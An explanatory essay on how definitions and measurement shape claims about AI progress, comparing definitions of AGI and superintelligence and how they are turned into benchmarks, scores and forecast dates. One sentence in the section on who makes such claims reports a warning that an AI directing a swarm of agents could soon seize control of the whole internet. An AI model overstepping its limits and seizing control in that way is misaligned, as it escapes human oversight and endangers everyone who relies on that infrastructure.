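# Definitions and measurement in claims about AI progress and superintelligence timelines

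## The steps behind a claim about AI progress

A typical claim about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) pairs a level of ability with a year, as in "AI will reach superintelligence by 2030". Superintelligence means, roughly, AI far beyond humans across nearly all intellectual work. Heads of AI companies, researchers, forecasters and government bodies all make such claims, and some of the dates are now close. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported in June 2026 that the head of OpenAI had settled on 2030 and that rival AI billionaires expected an earlier date. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, estimated that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

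Anyone defending a claim about when AI will reach superintelligence has to go through seven steps, because nobody can directly observe how far a machine is from it. The steps are to define the target; choose an operationalisation, meaning an observable test or event that stands in for the target; write or pick the test itself; run a system on it; turn the output into a score; fit a trend to the scores of successive systems; and extend the trend to a date. Headlines usually include only the target and the date, but an error at any step in between can push the date earlier or later.

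### From a target to a date

The most common problem with a target is that it is vague. To "surpass human intelligence" could mean to surpass one average adult, the best specialist in each field, or all of humanity working together, and these would be different systems, reached at different dates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is also vague, and NDTV noted that neither term has an agreed threshold. A single term also has to cover uneven abilities. Turner described current models as already superintelligent "in many ways" at mathematics, but cautioned in the same conversation that AI can still fall short in common sense.

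An operationalisation replaces the target with something an observer can check. The fault that can enter at this step is substitution, where the stand-in is easier than the target, harder, or just different. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a remedy from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested things such as democracy and ideology. The remedy is to separate four levels. The background concept is everything people loosely mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which specifies the observable signs that count and how they combine. Measurement instruments, such as tasks and scoring rules, apply the definition, and measurements are the results. Separating the levels lets a lawyer or a teacher argue about whether the definition is right without understanding the software that applies it. In an earlier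 version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that AI researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, with little or no definition in between.

The instrument is most often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark can have wrong answers in its key, or its questions can appear in a model's training data. A deeper fault is weak construct validity, which means that the test is a poor measure of the ability its users take it to measure. For example, a learner can memorise every road sign and get full marks on a written driving test but still be unable to park, while a good driver who has just arrived from abroad can fail because she reads the language slowly. Both scores count the right answers accurately,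 but they overrate the learner's driving and underrate the newcomer's. Examiners could check whether people with high marks later have fewer crashes, which would test predictive validity. Wallach and colleagues add that such a check holds only for the use in which it was made, so a benchmark that ranks this year's models well may still be a bad guide to AI in 2030.

Outsiders see less of the run than of any other step. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of text, which lets it answer questions, write computer code or hold a conversation. Its developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the output improves, rather than writing its rules by hand, as Obsolete's book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* explains. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, currently the newest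 from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a test and limits its time or cost. The fault to look for in this step is a difference in test conditions. A model can look much weaker than it is if it had a small budget and no tools, and fifty attempts at each question can make it look much stronger than a rival that had one.

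A score means little until someone compares it with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The baseline can also be misleading, because it depends on who took the test. A system may beat students who were paid a small amount to take part but lose to specialists, and the phrase "better than humans" leaves out which people were tested.

A trend needs scores from several systems over time. One widely used series, from the evaluation group METR, tracks the length of tasks that systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Trends are misleading when people pick the points that suit them or when test conditions change between points. Saturation can also make a trend misleading. The best systems score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them, and the curve flattens while the systems are still improving.

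The forecast then rests on the assumption, which may be wrong, that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. A careful forecaster gives a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. Journalists often print only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. A forecaster whose median is 2030 can still think there is a 25% chance that the milestone will come after 2040.

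Some arithmetic helps to show how much each fault matters. Suppose that a measured quantity doubles every *d* months, that it stands at *M* today, and that the target requires *L*. Then:

wait in months = *d* × log₂(*L* ÷ *M*)

In an invented example where *L* is a thousand times *M* and *d* is six months, the wait is about five years. A lenient test that reports four times the true value of *M* shortens the forecast by one year. If the true doubling time is nine months rather than the assumed six, the wait is two and a half years longer. Errors of that size matter but are tolerable. *L* is the bigger problem, because there is no agreed figure for the level at which superintelligence begins, and without one the formula gives no date. A forecaster can instead choose a milestone that has a number, but the formula then gives a date for that milestone, and whether it amounts to superintelligence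 must be argued separately.

### Who makes the claims

AI laboratories publish scores with their new models, and investors use these scores. In the second quarter of 2026, the data firm PitchBook (2026) rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage at 9.0. It cited the company's lead on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

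Strong claims about capability can also harm the laboratory that makes them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. A month later the company filed to sell shares, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. One was that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, leading to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a long review of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was downplaying the danger quite a lot, even though its core business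 plan was to have AI build better AI. A laboratory therefore does not always have an interest in exaggerating, because the same statement about capability can attract a buyer and alarm a regulator. Its emphasis may shift with the audience.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI rely on being seen as credible, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they also depend on laboratories for access to unreleased models, and they get more attention for a striking result than for a dull one. Forecasters gain an audience by predicting a near date and seldom suffer much for being wrong, because their forecasts are checked only years later. There are also fewer forecasters than the number of forecasts suggests. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from just three sources: the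 earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

A government that believes an inflated claim about AI progress may spend money on a machine that is never built, and one that dismisses a sound claim may not have rules ready in time. Governments have acted on such judgements before. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Britain ended support for AI research in all but two universities after the Lighthill report of the early 1970s.

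### Early dated predictions

AI researchers have named targets without tests since the field began. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 finding out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems but gave no test for what would count as one. This is odd, because later in the proposal they call a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, think the plan was careful in most respects. They attribute its failure to the proposers' assumption that, having captured a little of their intuitive understanding of certain concepts in formal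 models, they could capture the rest.

Researchers soon began attaching dates to their predictions. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978; by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of the originals, warns against making these men sound sillier than they were. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many kinds of work, and Minsky vehemently denied a much-quoted line from a 1970 magazine that had him promising average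 human intelligence in three to eight years. The field was also divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Only the chess prediction came with a clear test. A computer beat the reigning champion in 1997, about thirty years late, but even then there was room to dispute whether the prediction had failed. In the emails of Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon calls his 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". Chess also proved a poor stand-in for the larger target. Some early researchers had believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour, but the machine that won in 1997 could only play chess.

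### Three questions that people run together

A claim about AI progress depends on whether a system did what people reported, whether the rate of progress is as stated, and whether the target has a definite meaning. An argument from November 2026 shows how easily people use the answer to one of these questions to settle all three. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. Two days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported.

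The evidence for what the system did is unusually good. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as about 17 million lines and reports that two Lean organisations certified it within a day. Anthropic's shares had begun trading that week, which would be a reason for suspicion if the check relied on anyone's word. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* held in late November that it was too early to call the solution confirmed, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The certification also doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising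 approach and worked with the model for about six weeks, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The same event could be reported as "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" or "a specialist proved it with AI", and the two descriptions credit the system with different abilities.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) recounts that Wang compared the proof with the performance of OpenAI's o3 model, which began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, in December 2024. These two feats, nearly two years apart, are good evidence that ability rose a great deal. But they have no common scale, so we can't tell from them how fast it rose or whether the pace is increasing. Measuring that requires running successive systems on the same tasks under the same conditions.

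Anews took Wang's target to be systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field, including scientific research. Wang extends the claim from mathematics to other fields by arguing that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. But chemists are good at research partly because of their know-how and experiments, and a proof in number theory cannot settle whether those count towards superintelligence. If they do, the gaps Wang lists are gaps in superintelligence itself. If they don't, a system could be superintelligent while chemists still outperform it at chemistry.

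Obsolete recommends setting aside arguments over what counts as true "thinking" and asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. Those two questions are enough for many purposes, but a claim about when superintelligence will arrive also needs a definition of superintelligence, because the date depends on it. A sceptic may be correct that nobody has defined superintelligence, but that doesn't reveal a gap in Alpöge's proof or show that progress is slow. The Riemann hypothesis was a well-defined problem by the standard of the Dartmouth proposal, and a machine has checked the answer.

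## What "intelligence" and "general intelligence" are taken to mean

Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, so they cannot check claims about it the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews several dozen definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and finds a basic split between those based on what someone can do now and those based on how quickly someone can learn. An adult is more intelligent than a young child under the first kind of definition, but the child may be more intelligent under the second. The split matters for AI because a language model can know more than any adult and still retain nothing from the previous day's work.

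### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By an agent they mean anything that acts, including a person. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, such as a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a right guess. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

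Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π) is the "universal intelligence" of the agent π.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", a basic universal computer.
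- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. For example, an intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule also fits and gives 58. Under this formula Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, has very low intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

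Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Some programs run forever, and because there is no general way to tell which ones, there is no general way to find the shortest program that describes an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical substitute. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length.

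The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. A program that is short on one machine can be long on another, so the ranking of two agents can change with the machine. Legg and Hutter knew this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect has no limit. For any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which an agent that behaves that way scores as close to the maximum as one likes. In the case of doing nothing, the machine has a very short program for an environment that is ordinary until the agent does something and then gives zero reward forever. Because its program is so short, this environment carries nearly all the weight in the score. A similar construction gives a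 score near zero to AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on the original machine. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking a natural one.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

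Legg and Hutter's best defence is that a definition need not also be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept in its strongest form and accept that every test falls short of it. Developers who train a model towards a known benchmark are doing much the same thing as the person who constructs the sequence.

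### The efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet puts learning at the centre. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) he argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any amount of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks:

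I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the person measuring puts on solving it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, each weighted by its probability P(C). GD, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the gap between what the system can learn from the training situations and what the task requires. P stands for priors, the share of the solution the system contained before training, and E for experience, the relevant new information it received during training.

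In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task where generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.6 for both. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio of GD to priors plus experience is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first is four times as intelligent as the second on that task, though an examiner who looked only at their answers would rate them equal.

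Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He thinks intelligence can currently be measured meaningfully only over the range of tasks that matter to humans, and that a fair comparison should assume only the knowledge humans are born with, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His formula still faces the practical obstacle, because GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. As a workable test, he offered a set of grid puzzles, which was the origin of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that the whole everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

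### Percentiles, paid work and profit

Most claims about AGI rely on looser definitions that compare AI with people. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its upper levels. "Competent" AI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo reached Virtuoso as a narrow system, while the general systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

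The grid improves on a single threshold by allowing for degrees of AGI. Its weak point is the phrase "most tasks", because a system's rating depends on which tasks are included, and developers can more easily find tests for tasks that computers already do well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, when a system can be more or less broad. They propose five levels of breadth instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing efforts still lack full coverage of human cognition and robust comparisons with people.

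OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something that matters to almost everyone, but it leaves open whether to count work by hours, wages or occupations. Which work is economically valuable also changes over time. When a machine does a task cheaply, the task's market value tends to fall, and people shift to work the machine can't do. An AI could therefore take over most of the valuable work of 2018 and still not meet the definition if it is applied to the work of a later year.

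The wording had legal consequences, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between the companies would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Verge both interpreted as the end of the clause.

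A profit target suits a contract because it is easy to check, but it substitutes earnings for intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with little competition, while a generally intelligent system might earn far less if rivals offered something similar for free. The panel would have relied on experts' judgement instead of an accountant's, but the experts would still have had to decide what counted as general intelligence.

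### Ten domains of human ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from psychology. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. It gave them ten domains, each worth 10 points. A total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

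| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

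OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the totals are out of date, but the profile shows how the method treats uneven ability. The zero for memory storage reflects tests such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or summarising a draft the user showed the model the day before. The 10 for mathematics is the maximum. The domain covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and a system that can also prove new theorems gains no further points.

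*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the fixed list of domains as a strength, since nobody can pass a system by testing only what it does well. It adds that the definition leaves unclear whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when prompted. Legg and Hutter raised a more basic worry about human tests in 2007. These tests assume that the test-taker is not a bundle of programs, each written for one type of question, but a computer may be. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by describing tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, so testers can bring new questions.

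The equal weights have drawn the most direct criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the simple average and proposes an alternative that rewards coherence across the domains. The choice of average can greatly change the result. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage has an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero.

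### One uneven system under six definitions

A hypothetical system beats expert mathematicians and does most other desk work about as well as the median skilled adult, but it forgets each session when the session ends, so it cannot learn on the job.

| Definition | Is the system general? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | The formula gives a score without a pass mark. Forgetting lowers the score wherever success depends on earlier lessons. |
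| Chollet | No | A trained network that has stopped learning is a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process. |
| Levels of AGI | Arguably, at "Competent" | It reaches the median on most tasks, but the tasks on the general side of the grid include learning new skills. |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Matching the median worker falls short of outperforming people, and many jobs take weeks to learn. |
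| Profit test reported for the Microsoft agreement | Only if it can earn enough | About $100 billion in profit would qualify it, whatever it can or cannot learn. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It can score 90% at best, and AGI requires 100%. |

The description of the grid's general side comes from an adapted version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The system qualifies as Competent AGI if "most tasks" can leave out learning new skills, but not if such learning is required.

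Expert mathematical ability does not decide any of the six verdicts, so these definitions would lend little support to Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann proof even if he claimed only general intelligence. A system's inability to learn on the job matters much more, and the definitions differ on whether it is disqualifying.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists serious claims made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away. The February 2026 claim came from *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. It concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist, according to Daily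 Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Chen and colleagues start by assuming that humans have general intelligence, and argue that AI should not have to meet standards that people don't meet. Human general intelligence comes in degrees, so a gap in one ability need not rule a system out. The evidence in their opening, which Conffab and Briefly reproduce, includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments supported. They also cite a Turing test, in which judges hold a typed conversation and guess whether the other party is human. In March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of responding to each success by moving their prediction of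 failure to something just beyond what AI has achieved.

The Turing test is the weakest item on that list. If judges pick the machine as human more often than they pick people, they are responding to something other than whether it is human, perhaps its manner of conversation. Legg and Hutter describe a contest in which a judge classed a real person as a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The mathematical and scientific results are harder to dismiss. They show high ability in several kinds of work, but not how often the same systems fail at ordinary tasks.

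*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because people use "AGI" to name a milestone with large consequences. A system could be generally intelligent in the way a schoolchild is and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. The reply's larger objection is that the question is the wrong one to ask.

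Another objection is that the comparison judges minds and models only by their outputs, ignoring that the concept of intelligence comes from humans and that engineers designed language models to predict text. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether intelligence is a matter of how a system works or of how well it performs. Legg and Hutter held that an agent's internal workings are irrelevant if it does well in a wide range of environments. On their view, knowing how a machine works is no reason to deny that it is intelligent.

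Much of the remaining dispute is about what a system can lack and still count as generally intelligent. A few months before the comment appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 at 57% of AGI, partly because it stored no long-term memories. Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia who cannot form new memories may still reason, converse and do arithmetic, and that few people would deny that she is generally intelligent. Reynolds could answer that she relies on decades of experience from before her injury, and that most employers would not consider her able to do a new job. Both descriptions of her are accurate, but they support different uses of the term "general intelligence", and further tests of AI will not settle which use is right.

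### Whether there is a single scale

Phrases such as "human-level" and "smarter than humans" imply that intelligence is one quantity, like height. Psychologists have long argued over whether it is. Legg and Hutter recall that Louis Thurstone identified seven primary mental abilities, that J. P. Guilford's theory had 120 categories and later 150, and that Howard Gardner proposed separate "intelligences" for music, language and other fields. If these abilities are independent, a single total doesn't show which ones a system has. Two systems could each score 50% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and have no ability in common, if one got full marks in only five domains and the other in only the remaining five.

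The main evidence on the other side is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which psychologists estimate from the correlations among test scores. Many now combine the two views in a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind the ten domains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this literature.

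A common factor can appear in AI scores too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, depends on scores that rise and fall together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten domain scores rose, three stayed the same and none fell. But scores may be correlated across models because newer models have more data and computing power behind them, which could improve many abilities at once even if those abilities have nothing else in common. The factor would then be a good summary of how recent and how large a model is. It would also be weak evidence about abilities outside the tests, since one ability can lag far behind the others, as GPT-5's zero for memory storage shows.

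The objection weakens claims of progress less than claims of parity with humans. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every domain, so it was more capable under any weighting of the ten domains. GPT-5 and a well-educated adult cannot be ranked this way, because Hendrycks and colleagues judged the AIs of 2025 to be far smarter than people at some tasks but narrower overall.

### Milestones instead of a vague term

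Toner accepts that vague words can be useful and compares AGI to a cloud, which from far away is a single object that anyone can point towards. In the early 2000s every AI system did one narrow job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, and "general" was enough to indicate something very different. She argues that current AI is inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. A system might have met all the definitions at about the same time if abilities had advanced evenly, but because they advance unevenly, years could pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next.

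She recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change name the development that would cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could speed up further progress; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause lasting job losses; and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. For more dramatic forecasts, she suggests physical signs, such as a civilisation's energy output growing tenfold each year. People who agree on the facts about AI can then debate whether a milestone would have the claimed effect, which they cannot do while they mean different things by AGI.

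The proposal's own terms are still partly vague. AI research could count as fully automated when no human writes code, or only when no human chooses the projects, and judging whether a system is "as adaptable as humans" requires the kind of measure that Chollet was looking for. But these questions are narrower, and a survey or contract can state its answer in a sentence or two.

Loose definitions of intelligence cause fewer problems in research than in forecasting. Chollet offers his definition as a "North Star" that points towards more flexible systems, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence. It led to a concrete test, so it was useful even to researchers who never accepted it as the full meaning of the word. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes using AGI this way and tabulates competing definitions, which differ over whether AI must match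 people, surpass the smartest of them or merely be flexible and reliable. Researchers who follow different definitions may build different and equally valuable systems, but forecasters who do so may give dates years apart even when they agree about what AI will be able to do.

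## What "superintelligence" is taken to mean

Superintelligence is a higher target than AGI, so a definition has to specify both what a system must be able to do and how far it must surpass people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word generally refers to theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI. In September 2026, the word gained two new meanings in Washington. A presidential order applied it to everything federal law already called AI, and a bill in Congress proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who build superintelligence.

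### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could improve on its own design in turn, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

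The definition requires more than this argument needs, because a machine that is better than people at designing machines could set off an explosion even if it were hopeless at poetry or diplomacy. The definition is also too weak in one respect, because Good compares the machine with individuals, whereas teams design modern chips and frontier models. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally good engineers and a machine does the work of ten of them. The machine surpasses every individual engineer but adds only 1% to the company's effort. To set off an explosion, it would have to make a large difference to the whole team's progress, perhaps by running in many copies.

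Many researchers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In a 1998 essay, he had compared it with "the best human brains", while the book refers only to humans. Bostrom says that a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at nothing else. He also describes three possible forms of superintelligence: a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group, and a mind that is at least as fast as a person's and vastly better in quality.

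### Breadth, margin, comparison and form

Good required superiority in "all" intellectual activities and Bostrom in "virtually all" domains, but neither says how to divide intellectual work into domains. That choice can determine whether a system qualifies. Suppose a system beats everyone at mathematics and nobody at anything else. If mathematics is one of ten domains, the system leads in 10% of them. Splitting mathematics into 20 branches and leaving the other nine domains whole would put the same system ahead in 20 of 29 domains, or 69%.

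"Far surpass" and "greatly exceeds" also don't specify how large the margin must be. Some activities allow no large margin. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child. In chess, ratings make the margin measurable, and a 400-point rating lead predicts that the stronger player will take about 91% of the available points. Diplomacy and medical research have no such scale, so two observers could watch the same system negotiate a treaty and disagree about whether it was slightly or greatly better than an ambassador.

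Bostrom's change from "the best human brains" to "humans" affects the comparison because the book's wording doesn't specify which humans, or how many together, a system must outperform. A system that diagnoses illness better than a typical doctor may do worse than the best specialist in each disease, and a system that outperforms each specialist may still do worse than a hospital full of them.

The last open question is whether speed or numbers alone can make a system superintelligent. A mind that ran at ten thousand times human speed would finish five years of work in about four and a half hours, though it might never have an idea beyond a person's reach. A million copies of a competent accountant could audit every company in a country and still fail to prove a hard theorem. Bostrom counts fast minds and large groups as superintelligent if their advantage is big enough. A forecaster who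 agrees with him has to predict the supply of chips as well as the quality of the models, because the chips determine how many copies can run and how fast.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that US documents would say "super" instead, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that three days earlier he had asked his followers to choose a name from Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the change an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

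Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private companies and contains no penalty. For the time being, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. 15 U.S.C. § 9401 defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

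The statute describes what a system does but sets no standard for how well it must do it. The order therefore applies "superintelligence", a word that implies a very high threshold, to a category that has none. Under this definition, superintelligence has existed for decades, and a federal report could correctly state that SI use doubled in a year because more offices had bought mail-sorting software. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary controls and audits are meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord therefore concerns a very different set of systems from the order, although both use the same key term.

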